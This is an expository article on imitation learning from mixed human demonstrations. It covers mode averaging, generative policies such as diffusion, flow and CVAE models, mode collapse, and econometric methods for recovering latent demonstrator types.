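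A different training method won't necessarily help. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behavior, adversarial imitation learning matches frequencies over the whole run instead of fitting only the next action. The weaving clone would still match the two cyclists perfectly under a method that compares only the frequencies of situations and actions.

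Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, discuss a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. They observe that people commit to one side by letting their earlier actions guide their later ones, which makes it hard even to define the "expert policy" that the robot should copy. Their main guarantee covers what happens at each time step. To guarantee that whole runs also match, they must assume that the demonstrators' memory goes back no further than the recent history the policy receives.

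### What memory changes

A **history-conditioned policy** also sees the earlier steps of the run, so it can work out whose run it is continuing. After actions a₁, …, aₜ in situations s₁, …, sₜ, the probability that the run belongs to demonstrator i is proportional to

wᵢ · πᵢ(a₁|s₁) · … · πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ)

An exact clone with this memory uses these probabilities as its weights. It still chooses a side at random at the first bollard. If it goes left, the probability of the right-hand cyclist drops to zero, so the clone goes left nine more times.

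It takes slightly longer to identify people who are less consistent. If each cyclist keeps to their usual side 90% of the time, one pass on the left makes it 90% likely that the run comes from the cyclist who usually passes on the left, and two in a row raise that to almost 99%.

In *A property of sequential control processes* (1966), Strauch and Veinott proved the general result for processes with finitely many situations and decisions. If someone picks a rule at random at the start and follows it throughout, a single rule can give each possible course of events the same probability as that procedure does. An exact clone with full memory therefore behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random before each run and copied that person to the end.

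Zhan and colleagues found something similar when they tried to defeat a clone that had memory. In preliminary tests, the training could no longer produce good experts with a bad clone. Each expert pair and its clone either both performed nearly optimally or were both badly impaired.

A policy that minimizes squared error still fails even with memory. At the first bollard it has nothing to remember, so it outputs the midpoint of the demonstrated actions and rides into the bollard.

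### A majority of three

The other way to pick an action is to take the most likely one. With the two cyclists, this can restore consistency. If 51% of the runs come from the cyclist who goes left, the clone goes left at every bollard. It never rides like the other cyclist, but each of its runs looks exactly like one person's.

With three people it can instead produce a composite, like the one of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose three people's choices follow the same pattern as those habits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

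- first person: (1, 1, 0)
- second person: (1, 0, 1)
- third person: (0, 1, 1)

At every step, two of the three people choose 1. A memoryless clone that always takes the most common action therefore produces the sequence (1, 1, 1), which none of them chose. If the clone samples instead, it matches one of the three people in 12 out of 27 runs on average and produces (1, 1, 1) in 8 out of 27.

Whether (1, 1, 1) is good depends on the task. If 1 is the correct answer every time, as with the phone number, the clone gets three right and each person gets two. But suppose each 1 means training that day, and a valid plan has exactly one rest day in three. Then each person's plan is valid, but the clone's is not, because it has no rest day. The records are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which case applies from data about what people did, however much we collect.

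A clone that conditions on its earlier answers avoids the failure but also loses the gain. After two 1s, it has identified the first person, so it finishes with a 0. Its training plan is now valid, but on the test it gets two answers right, like everyone else. It keeps the gain only if each person's mistakes are independent from one question to the next. If each person errs at random on a third of the questions, earlier answers don't help predict later ones, and the clone answers 1 throughout, with or without memory.

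List and Pettit describe the same pattern in group decisions in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Three employees are considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. A majority therefore accepts every claim, but all three oppose the sacrifice. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

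They also prove that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. No method can always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete, consistent and logically closed set for the group if it meets three requirements:

- It accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It ignores who made which judgment.
- It decides every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question.

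A memoryless clone that takes the most common action has all three features. It accepts any set of records, gets no information about who made them, and chooses each action using only the records for the current situation. The theorem is about logically connected judgments, so it applies to a policy only when the task connects one choice to another, as the rest-day rule does.

The ways List and Pettit discuss for a group to avoid inconsistent majority judgments have counterparts in imitation. A group can appoint one member to decide, just as a policy can copy one chosen demonstrator. A group can also settle some questions first and let those answers determine the rest, which is roughly what memory allows a policy to do. Or its members can become more alike, and a fairly weak kind of likeness is enough. If an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who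 says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, the majority's answers are exactly those of the person in the middle.

Suppose three drivers pull out into traffic only when the gap is at least four, six and eight seconds, respectively. The most common action is to wait at a gap of five seconds and to go at a gap of seven. A clone that always takes the most common action therefore resembles one of its demonstrators, the middle driver.

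A group can also choose to act only on very large majorities. List and Pettit report that its judgments on k questions are sure to be consistent if each has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Suppose a policy copies people who each always act the same way in the same situation. If every action in a run of k steps has that much support, at least one person would take all of them, because fewer than 1/k of the people disagree at each step, so fewer than all of them disagree at any point in the run. For three steps, support must exceed two thirds, which the three-person example narrowly misses. For ten steps, it must exceed 90%.

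### What to expect from real training

No real policy is trained on unlimited data or fits its data perfectly. Block and colleagues add that policies in practice usually respond to camera images or touch rather than the full physical state, and that they don't receive the time step. Leaving out the time step lets the same policy handle tasks of different lengths and start again after an obstacle interrupts it, but it also removes one of the conditions that guarantee average performance.

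The table shows what each combination would produce with unlimited data and a perfect fit, assuming that differences between people last for the whole run. The last column lists the further conditions that real training often fails to meet.

| Loss | What the policy sees | How it acts | Expected outcome | Conditions that real training often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Present situation | Outputs the mean | Mode averaging | None; perfect training still gives the midpoint |
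| Squared error | Whole run so far | Outputs the mean | Mode averaging at the first choice that divides people | None up to that choice; afterward, no record matches the run |
| Negative log-likelihood | Present situation | Samples | The pool's frequencies and average reward, but inconsistent runs where people's paths cross | Full view of the situation; a clock; the same starting points |
| Negative log-likelihood | Present situation | Takes the most likely action | Mode collapse, or a composite that may beat everyone or fit no valid plan | Full view of the situation; average reward has no guarantee without sampling |
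| Negative log-likelihood | Whole run so far | Samples | A randomly chosen demonstrator's behavior, consistent throughout each run | Memory of the whole run; the same starting points |
| Negative log-likelihood | Whole run so far | Takes the most likely action | Usually one demonstrator's behavior, and the same one every time | Memory of the whole run; average reward has no guarantee without sampling |

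## The view that the policy needs a richer model of actions

On this view, the problem is what the policy can output, not the records of the cyclists and the bollard. A **regression policy** outputs a single action, so it cannot represent "left or right". The proposed solution is a **generative policy**, which learns a probability distribution over actions and samples from it.

There is a good theoretical argument for a richer model of actions, because the guarantee of average reward applies to a policy that copies the pooled frequencies exactly but not to one that outputs the mean action. A richer model also needs no record of who produced which demonstration, and it preserves alternatives. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with several sets of joint angles. Averaging the sets may produce one that doesn't reach the point, while keeping only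 one discards options the robot may need when an obstacle is in the way.

Many roboticists now hold this view. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that recent policies increasingly use generative models to handle the variety in human demonstrations. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) calls mode averaging a "fundamental limitation" of traditional behavioral cloning and says that diffusion policies, one kind of generative policy, address it.

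### How a policy can represent separate modes

The oldest method is the mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop described in 1994. It outputs a set of bell curves, each with its own center, width and weight. In the bollard example, it could output one curve centered on −1 and another on +1, each with a weight of one half. The policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws a steering angle from it. The developer has to fix the number of curves in advance.

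In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues proposed a different kind of network, which takes a situation and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy. The policy then searches for the action with the lowest energy. Lower energy means higher probability, as *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) explains, so the network can represent the two ways around the bollard as two valleys with a hill between them. To train the network, the researchers draw random counterexamples ã₁, ã₂, … for each recorded action *a* and minimize

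−log [ e^(−E(s,a)) / (e^(−E(s,a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(s,ãⱼ))) ]

Training lowers the energy of the recorded action relative to the counterexamples. Florence and colleagues also prove that a continuous energy function can represent both sudden switches between actions and several correct actions in one situation. One such function is the distance to the nearest correct pair of situation and action. A continuous regression network, by contrast, has to pass through intermediate actions when it switches from one action to another.

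Energy functions are hard to train in practice, as Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) report in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*. Searching for the lowest energy can also undo some of the benefit, because a thorough search will end in the deepest valley every time, even if it is only slightly deeper than the others.

*Behavior Transformers* (2022) treats predicting an action partly as a choice among clusters of similar actions. It first groups the recorded actions into k clusters. The network then outputs a probability for each cluster and a correction that moves the cluster's center to a precise action. Of the corrections, only the one for the cluster containing the recorded action counts toward the training loss. Otherwise, training would fit every cluster's correction to every recorded action, and the predictions would again blend different modes.

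*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), which introduced a successor called VQ-BeT, points out that clusters combine different modes when k is too small and split one mode into several when k is too large. VQ-BeT replaces the clusters with codes that a network learns from the data. One code describes the action roughly, and another describes what the first left out.

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) gives the policy an extra input that can indicate the mode. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used one in a method called ACT. It predicts an **action chunk**, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy looks again. During training, an encoder network compresses the demonstrated chunk into a few numbers, the latent code, and a decoder network reconstructs the chunk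 from the code and the situation. If the code contains the equivalent of "left", the decoder doesn't need to average. (The code describes a chunk; using a code to represent a person is a separate idea.)

When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so a CVAE policy usually draws a code at random from a simple distribution. The decoder can handle random codes only if they resemble the ones it met in training, so the loss includes a penalty:

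loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's codes ‖ random codes)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a chunk's distribution of codes is from the distribution of random codes, and β is the weight of the penalty.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise of varying strength to recorded action chunks and trains a network to predict the noise. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a usable chunk remains. Chi and colleagues describe each step as a small, noisy move downhill on an energy landscape. The network learns the landscape's slope instead of its height, so training doesn't require counterexamples.

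The network still minimizes squared error, so it still averages, but only over the actions that could have produced its noisy input. Suppose the recorded steering angle is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the network receives *x*, that angle plus noise with standard deviation σ. Its best estimate of the original angle is tanh(*x*/σ²). If *x* is 0.5 and σ is 3, the estimate is 0.06, because either angle could easily have produced *x*. If σ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.96, because +1 almost certainly did. The policy therefore starts by aiming close to the bollard and turns to one side as the noise falls. Which side it takes depends on the random numbers it draws.

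Flow policies are similar, but during training the network receives a point on the straight line between random noise *u* and a recorded chunk *a*, and learns to predict *a* − *u*, the direction from the noise to the chunk. To act, the policy starts at a random point and follows the predicted directions until it reaches a chunk.

### The original claims

Florence and colleagues compared implicit policies with regression on a real robot that pushed blocks, using 60 trials per method on each task.

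| Task | Demonstrations | Implicit | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the red block into place, then the green one | 95 | 85% | 35% |
| Push both blocks into place, in either order | 410 | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm to spare | 223 | 83% | 7% |
| Sort eight blocks by color | 502 | 48% | 20% |

Multiple modes explain only part of this advantage. The gap was smaller when the robot could push the blocks in either order than when the order was fixed, although the either-order task also had more demonstrations, which may have helped regression. The gap was largest on the insertion task, which Florence and colleagues say requires very abrupt changes of action. They also tested a simulated task that had abrupt changes but only one right answer in each situation. Implicit policies reached 95% success with up to 16 dimensions of movement, while regression reached it with up to 8.

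Chi and colleagues tested a diffusion policy on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In one task, Push-T, the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the tip that pushes the block could go around it on either side, and the diffusion policy was equally likely to take either route. An implicit policy and a mixture policy favored one side. Behavior Transformer had a rich model of actions, but it did not keep to one side within a run. The researchers attribute this to sampling each action separately, which allows consecutive actions to come from different modes. The diffusion policy samples a whole chunk of actions at once, which keeps them consistent with each other.

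Their results on robomimic, which Guo and colleagues also used, are more relevant to pooling. On the square-nut task, the mixture policy succeeded in 73% of runs and the diffusion policy in 93% when the data came from proficient demonstrators. With data from people of mixed skill, the figures were 59% and 82%. Diffusion helped about as much with both datasets but didn't prevent the drop, which may be due entirely to the less skilled demonstrators rather than to conflicting modes.

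### Too strong a penalty erases the modes

These experiments mostly measured success, which doesn't show whether a policy has kept all the modes. Datres and colleagues asked what determines how many modes a policy keeps.

For a CVAE, the answer depends on how much information the latent code contains. If a situation has K equally common modes, a code that always identifies the right one must contain at least log K nats of information about the demonstrated action (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty in the loss is always at least as large as this information. Now consider a policy that ignores its code. It pays no penalty, and its loss is a fixed amount C, the error it makes by not knowing the mode. The policy with the lowest loss can do no worse than this, so β times its penalty is at most C. It can therefore separate the modes perfectly only if

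β ≤ C / log K

The condition is looser if the policy can make some mistakes. Datres and colleagues calculated that, on a simulated task with two modes, a policy could identify the mode 90% of the time only if β was below 1.25. With four modes, β had to be below 0.365.

In their experiments, the modes disappeared well before these limits. On the two-mode task, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs at β = 0.01, 90% at 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and none at 0.62. With four modes, success fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to 73% at 0.02 and zero at 0.04. Too small a weight also reduced success on the two-mode task, to 77% at β = 0.001, probably because random codes no longer resembled the ones in training.

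ACT's default weight is 10, which Datres and colleagues judge likely to produce policies with a single mode. On their two-mode task, a weight of 10 would allow at most 0.046 nats of information, while separating the modes perfectly takes 0.69. But C depends on the task and on how the developer scales the reconstruction error. Their sweep used a different network from ACT's and stopped at a weight of about 5, so the conclusion about ACT is an extrapolation.

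A developer can instead penalize only the overall distribution of codes. The codes for "left" and "right" can then stay apart, as long as all the codes together match the target distribution. This preserves information about the modes but can make random codes less reliable. Across the four simulated tasks, one policy of this type produced valid routes 72% of the time with codes from the encoder, which sees the demonstration, but only 57% of the time with random codes. For the ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%.

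### A smooth policy must sometimes aim between the modes

Diffusion and flow policies have no such penalty, but they do have a geometric limit. A deterministic sampler always turns a given random starting point *u* into the same chunk, G(*u*). Moving the starting point by one unit changes the chunk by at most L, the Lipschitz constant of G. If two modes are a distance Δ apart, the starting points that lead to them must therefore be at least Δ/L apart. Some of the points between them lead to actions in neither mode.

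For example, suppose that a steering angle clears the bollard only if it is at most −1 or at least +1. The policy computes the angle from a number drawn from a standard bell curve, and steers to each side equally often. Let L be the most the angle can change per unit change in that number. The safe ranges are 2 apart, so if L is 4, the numbers that lead to a crash fill a band at least 0.5 wide, which contains at least about 20% of draws. If L is 40, the minimum is about 2%.

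More modes require more of these bands. Datres and colleagues prove that the number of modes whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold is at most 1 plus a constant times L/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest distance between any two modes. The techniques developers often use to keep a network smooth can therefore push a policy toward fewer modes.

Datres and colleagues tested both limits on four simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy saw one picture of the starting position and had to output an entire 60-step route. The table shows how often the routes avoided the obstacles and reached a valid endpoint.

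| Task | Modes | Regression | CVAE | Flow | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around obstacles in a circle | 2 | 0% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Make two left-or-right choices | 4 | 0% | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Choose one of 16 corridors | 16 | 0% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
| Choose one of 16 goals | 16 | 0% | 48% | 49% | 44% |

Regression failed every time because it output an average of the valid routes. Each of the seven generative policies tested found at least 94% of the modes on the two 16-mode tasks, but their average success rates on those tasks ranged from only 37% to 52%.

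The geometric limit helps explain the failures of the flow and diffusion policies. The researchers took pairs of starting points that led to different valid routes and tried points on the line between each pair. About half of these points led to invalid routes on the 16-mode tasks, compared with almost none on the easier tasks. Relative to the distance between modes, the policies' output also changed less sharply from one mode to another on the harder tasks. So a generative policy can still average modes, but only in some of its runs.

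A test on a real surgical robot supported the view more strongly. The robot had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of an area it must not touch, and the researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. A policy trained by regression entered the forbidden area in all 20 trials. A flow policy used both sides and succeeded in 19. One CVAE-like policy used only one side and succeeded in 17, so keeping every mode wasn't necessary for this task. The researchers designed the task to have two modes, and they estimate that the standard simulated benchmarks contain few such conflicts.

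### Balanced data and a one-sided policy

A diffusion policy may keep only one of two modes even when both are equally common. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the Push-T block 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. They paired every example in each training batch with its mirror image to balance the two directions exactly, and trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed.

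On average, the policies turned the block in their preferred direction in 97.6% of runs. Eight of the ten used only one direction in all their 50 test runs. The preferred direction varied between seeds, so two developers with identical data could end up with policies that prefer opposite directions. The usual score would not have revealed the problem, since the policies covered 95% of the target on average.

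To test whether diffusion itself was responsible, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the recorded chunks, just as the tanh formula gives the ideal denoiser for −1 and +1. With the same sampling procedure, the ideal denoiser used both directions about equally. From 256 random starting points, its outputs matched 174 different recorded chunks, while the trained networks' outputs matched only 2.6 on average. The problem therefore lay in what the networks had learned.

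The researchers attribute this partly to the random pairing of actions and noise. In ordinary training, the same noise may be paired sometimes with a clockwise chunk and sometimes with a counterclockwise one. At high noise levels, the network should predict roughly their average. As the noise falls, it has to switch to one or the other, and it must learn how to do so from limited data. If it learns to switch too weakly, small accidents of training can send nearly every run in the same direction.

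Their measurements fit this explanation. At the noise level where the two modes begin to separate, they moved the noisy input along the line between them and recorded how much the predicted action changed. The ideal denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 and the trained network's by only 0.24. In the cyclist example, the network would have learned a nearly flat line where the tanh curve should rise steeply.

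Their remedy is to pair each chunk with noise that is already close to it. Suppose a batch contains the actions −1 and +1 and the noise values 0.3 and −0.8. Pairing them in that order gives a total distance of 1.3 + 1.8 = 3.1. Swapping the noise values reduces the total to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. An algorithm called Hungarian matching finds the pairing with the smallest total for the whole batch. The method needs no labels for the modes and doesn't change how the policy runs after training.

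| Task | Runs in the rarer mode: random pairing | Runs in the rarer mode: matching | Task score: random pairing | Task score: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Humanoid robot: fruit onto plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid robot: can into bin | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

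Matching also raised the network's response in Push-T from 0.24 to 1.93, still less than half the ideal. Since the two sets of policies differed only in how training paired actions with noise, the results are good evidence that random pairing contributes to the collapse. The evidence from the humanoid robot is weaker, because the researchers trained only one policy of each kind per task.

Recovering a mode can lower the success rate. On two further tasks with four modes each, ordinary training lost one mode completely. On the first task, matching brought the mode back in 16% of runs, but overall success fell from 100% to 93%. On the second, matching brought it back in 11% of runs, but overall success fell from 87% to 73%, and the policy succeeded in only 40% of the runs that used the recovered mode.

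The results also depend on when matching starts. When the researchers used it from the start of Push-T training, the policy covered only 90% of the target. When they started at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the policy took the more common direction in 65% of runs, and this rose to 77% when they waited until epoch 100. They therefore start matching once a policy scores at least 60%, if it still uses every mode.

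It remains unclear why Datres and colleagues' diffusion policies found nearly all of 16 modes in a navigation task, while Zhang and colleagues' usually lost one of two in Push-T. One difference is that the navigation policies output a whole route at once, while the Push-T policies received a new observation after every few actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this feedback can amplify a slight preference for one mode.

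## What econometrics says about recovering hidden types

A generative policy can learn that some cyclists pass a bollard on the left and others on the right without learning whether the same people always go left. To find out, a developer has to recover each person's **latent type**, an unrecorded, lasting trait that makes people behave differently from one another. Statisticians met this problem in the 1940s and 1950s while studying accidents. People who have had one accident are more likely to have another, either because some people are accident-prone or because an accident changes the person who has it.

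### Lasting differences and real effects of the past

People who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two explanations for this. Working may itself make later work more likely, for example by building skills. He calls this true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that surveys don't record, and past work is only a sign of those differences. He calls this spurious state dependence.

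Suppose half the people in a group choose action 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half choose it with probability 0.1, each time independently. Across the group, the chance of a 1 is 0.5. But someone who has just chosen 1 belongs to the first half with probability 0.9, so the chance of another 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a 0, it is 0.18. The pooled data look as if each choice strongly affected the next, even though each person's choices are independent.

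The explanation matters once somebody intervenes. If an instructor makes everyone choose 1 the first time, half of this group will choose 1 the second time. In a group with a real habit of repeating the last choice 82% of the time, 82% will choose 1 again. A policy cloned from records of free choices, with the last action as an input, would give choosing 1 again a probability of 0.82 in both groups. Heckman's example was a dispute about whether short-term job policies have lasting benefits. Edmund Phelps argued that they do, because work experience helps people stay employed. Cripps and Tarling assumed that people differ in how prone they are to unemployment, in which case the benefits would not last.

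Heckman tested the two explanations on married women in an American survey. Of 198 women aged 45 to 59, 83% worked either in all of the first three years or in none. The estimated effect of recent work on present work was 1.46 in a model without lasting differences between the women and 0.136 in his general model, so ignoring those differences exaggerated the effect about tenfold.

He also checked whether past work could stand in for the unrecorded differences between the women. A model that used past work this way predicted that about 2 of the 198 women would work in all of the next three years, but 76 did. A model with neither past work nor lasting differences predicted 37, which was still poor but much closer. So giving a model the previous action doesn't necessarily make up for leaving out lasting differences between people.

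The unrecorded influences on a woman's choices changed slowly, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. A demonstrator's style may also drift with practice, but most of the methods below assume that types stay fixed.

### How many choices per person

In each of these four populations, half of all choices are 1s:

| Population | One choice is 1 | Two choices are both 1 | Three choices are all 1 |
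|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a fair coin | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Half choose 1 with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.1 | 50% | 41% | 36.5% |
| 39% always choose 1, 61% choose it with probability 0.18 | 50% | 41% | 39.4% |
| Everyone repeats their last choice with probability 0.82 | 50% | 41% | 33.6% |

One choice per person is not enough to tell these populations apart, no matter how many people are observed. Two choices per person are enough to rule out the coin-flippers, and three are enough to distinguish the remaining populations.

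This works only because the people in the last row remember only one step. If they could use their whole history, identical people could reproduce the second row exactly by choosing 1 with probability 0.82 after one 1, 0.89 after two 1s, and so on. Strauch and Veinott's result guarantees that such a rule exists for any mixture of types. Behavior alone therefore can't prove that types exist, and researchers who want to recover them must assume some limit on memory.

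*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006 working paper; revised version published in 2009) shows how much data is enough to recover hidden types. If people choose between two actions in an unchanging situation, 2M − 1 choices per person are enough for M types, so three choices are enough for two types and five for three. If the situation changes, three choices per person can be enough for any number of types, provided there are enough different situations, because each one is another chance for the types to differ.

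For three types, the condition involves two situations, A and B. Let pₘ(A) be the probability that type m chooses action 1 in situation A. The table of numbers

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁(A) | p₁(B) |
| 1 | p₂(A) | p₂(B) |
| 1 | p₃(A) | p₃(B) |

must be invertible as a matrix, which here means that no type's probabilities lie on a straight line between the other two's. Suppose three pilots use the throttle to hold altitude with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both on straight stretches and in turns. The condition fails, because the second pilot is exactly the average of the other two. If the second pilot instead uses it with probability 0.8 on straight stretches and 0.2 in turns, the condition holds. With only two types, a single situation in which they act differently is enough.

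The result also requires that the previous choice not affect the present one once the present situation is known. An action taken in a given situation must have the same chances of leading to each next situation, whoever takes it, and any situation must be able to follow any other. The types must also differ in how they start, or the requirement rises to four periods.

When each choice does depend on the previous one, Kasahara and Shimotsu require six periods. Suppose farmers choose each year between corn and soybeans, and a researcher selects the fields that had corn in years 1, 3 and 5. Among selected fields of one type, the crops in years 2, 4 and 6 are three independent observations, because each depends only on the crops in neighboring years, which were corn in all these fields.

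Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, a working paper from Toulouse, found a gap in this argument. The researcher has to repeat the procedure for fields with soybeans in the odd years. Each round recovers the types in an arbitrary order, so the researcher doesn't know which type from one round matches which from the other. Hu and Shum had earlier solved this by assuming a known order, for example that one type always has the higher average choice.

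Higgins and Jochmans match the types using sequences that lead from one choice to another, such as a switch from corn to soybeans. This removes the need for a known order and reduces the number of periods required to four, or 3 + *p* if the present choice depends on the last *p* choices. With four periods, there must be at least as many possible choices as types. Some researchers still use the older requirement. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025), for example, assumes at least six periods.

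Crop records provide a real example. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) found that in the pooled data, the next crop depended on more than the last one, and attributed this to lasting differences between fields. It estimated three types:

| Type | Share of fields | How often corn follows corn |
|---|---|---|
| Rotators | 49.5% | 2–5% |
| Partial rotators | 33.1% | 39–43% |
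| Corn-heavy | 17.5% | 66–83% |

All three almost always plant corn after soybeans, so they differ noticeably only in what they plant after corn. At the midpoints of these ranges, a memoryless clone of the pooled fields would plant corn after corn about a third of the time, which is outside every type's range.

### Three ways to estimate the differences

**Fixed effects** methods estimate each person's trait as a separate number. Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017), in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, explain that this approach assumes nothing about how traits are distributed or how they relate to the situations people face. But each number is estimated from only one person's records. With three choices per person in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the estimated probabilities can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no estimate can equal 0.9 or 0.1.

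Errors in these numbers also distort estimates of whatever people have in common. Economists call this the incidental-parameters problem, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) sets out their example, in which each person's measurements vary around that person's own mean with a common variance θ. With T measurements per person, the estimate of θ is too low by θ/T.

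With two flights per pilot, the estimated variance is half the true one, because the estimated mean is always the midpoint of the two measurements. With ten flights, it is 10% too low. Recruiting more pilots doesn't help, since each one adds another mean to estimate. Fernández-Val and Weidner give a general rule that the bias is of order p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations.

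**Random coefficients** are an alternative when there are few records per person. The researcher assumes that everyone's traits come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution instead of each individual trait. For choices between separate options, the usual version is the mixed logit, which gives a sequence of choices the probability

P(a₁, …, a_T) = ∫ ∏ₜ [exp(β·xₜ(aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β·xₜ(b))] f(β) dβ

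xₜ(b) lists the features of option b at time t, β is how much a person cares about each feature, and f is the distribution of β across people. The product is inside the integral because each person keeps the same β throughout.

Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate, as closely as desired, any random-utility model, in which people choose the option they value most. That requires the right f, but researchers often assume a bell curve. A bell curve puts most people near the middle, where the group in the example has nobody. In *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, Pesaran and Yang (2023) simulated people who differed in how strongly their past affected their present. A method that assumed a bell curve could be severely biased when these people fell into two groups. Unlike fixed effects, random coefficients also usually require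 an assumption about how traits relate to the situations people face.

In a **finite mixture** model, the population contains only a few types. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) cites Heckman and Burton Singer's 1984 study of how long people stay unemployed as an early example in economics. Heckman and Singer assumed a mathematical form for each type's behavior but no particular distribution of types.

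The standard way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess about each type's share and behavior, and then repeats two steps:

1. For each person, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, given the current guess and everything they did.
2. Re-estimate each type's share and behavior from everyone's records, weighting each person by those probabilities.

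If 200 people from the example make three choices each, on average 73 choose 1 every time, 27 twice, 27 once and 73 never. If the algorithm starts with estimates that the two types are equally common and choose 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, someone with three 1s has a 77% chance of belonging to the first type, and someone with none has a 23% chance. Re-estimating with these weights raises the first type's probability of choosing 1 from 0.60 to 0.71. The next three rounds raise it to 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90, while the second type's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

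If the first guess is 0.5 for both types, the algorithm treats everyone as equally likely to belong to either and never moves from that guess. It may also settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so researchers try several starting points. Higgins and Jochmans did this in simulations with 500 people of two types, each making four choices. One type switched from the first option to the second with probability 0.8. The estimates of this probability averaged 0.794, with a standard deviation of 0.058 across simulated datasets, so four choices per person can work in practice when types differ this clearly.

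The researcher also has to decide how many types there are. In the lecture slides *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models*, Kasahara and Shimotsu show that two choices per person can give a lower bound on the number of types, even though they can't reveal what the types are like. In their example, people choose two 1s or two 0s with probability 0.41 each, and 1 then 0 or 0 then 1 with probability 0.09 each. If there were only one type and nobody's first choice affected their second, all four probabilities would be 0.25. So there must be at least two types, provided that nobody's first choice affects their second.

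### When pooling gives the right average

Researchers who need only the average response can sometimes estimate it with a pooled regression, without recovering types. *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels* (Pesaran and Smith, 1995) shows that this estimate is unbiased if people's responses differ randomly and past outcomes don't affect present ones. If past outcomes do affect present ones, the estimate can be badly wrong, and more data will not correct it.

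The reason is how pooling weights people. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, write the pooled estimate as a weighted average of individual responses. With one explanatory variable, it is

pooled slope = (v₁β₁ + … + vₙβₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

where βᵢ is person i's response and vᵢ is how much the variable varies in that person's records. The pooled slope is the true average if people with large responses don't have systematically more or less varied records than others.

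Driving can easily break this condition. Suppose one driver turns the wheel 2 degrees for every meter the car is off center, and another turns it 6. If both cars drift equally, the pooled slope is 4. But the first driver corrects less, so that car will probably drift further. If its position has nine times the variance of the other car's, the pooled slope is 2.4.

The problem is inherent when current outcomes depend on past ones. Suppose none of one driver's deviation from the center carries over to the next step, while 80% of the other's does. Their average persistence is 0.4. But if both face equally large random disturbances, the variance of the second driver's position is about 2.8 times the first's. The second driver therefore gets more weight in the pooled estimate, which is 0.59.

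Real estimates can differ by more than that. In their paper on autoregressions, Pesaran and Yang estimated how strongly Americans' earnings persist from one year to the next. Two standard methods that assume the same persistence for everyone gave about 0.3 and 0.9. Their own method, which lets persistence differ, gave averages between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on education and period. Estimating how widely people differed was much harder. In simulations with 100 people and five periods, the estimated variance across people often came out negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

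Pesaran and Smith's alternative, the **mean-group** estimator, fits each person separately and averages the results. For the two drivers, it gives the correct 0.4 if there is enough data on each. But individual estimates can be far off when each person has barely more observations than there are coefficients to estimate. Pesaran and Yang address this by shrinking the least reliable estimates before averaging.

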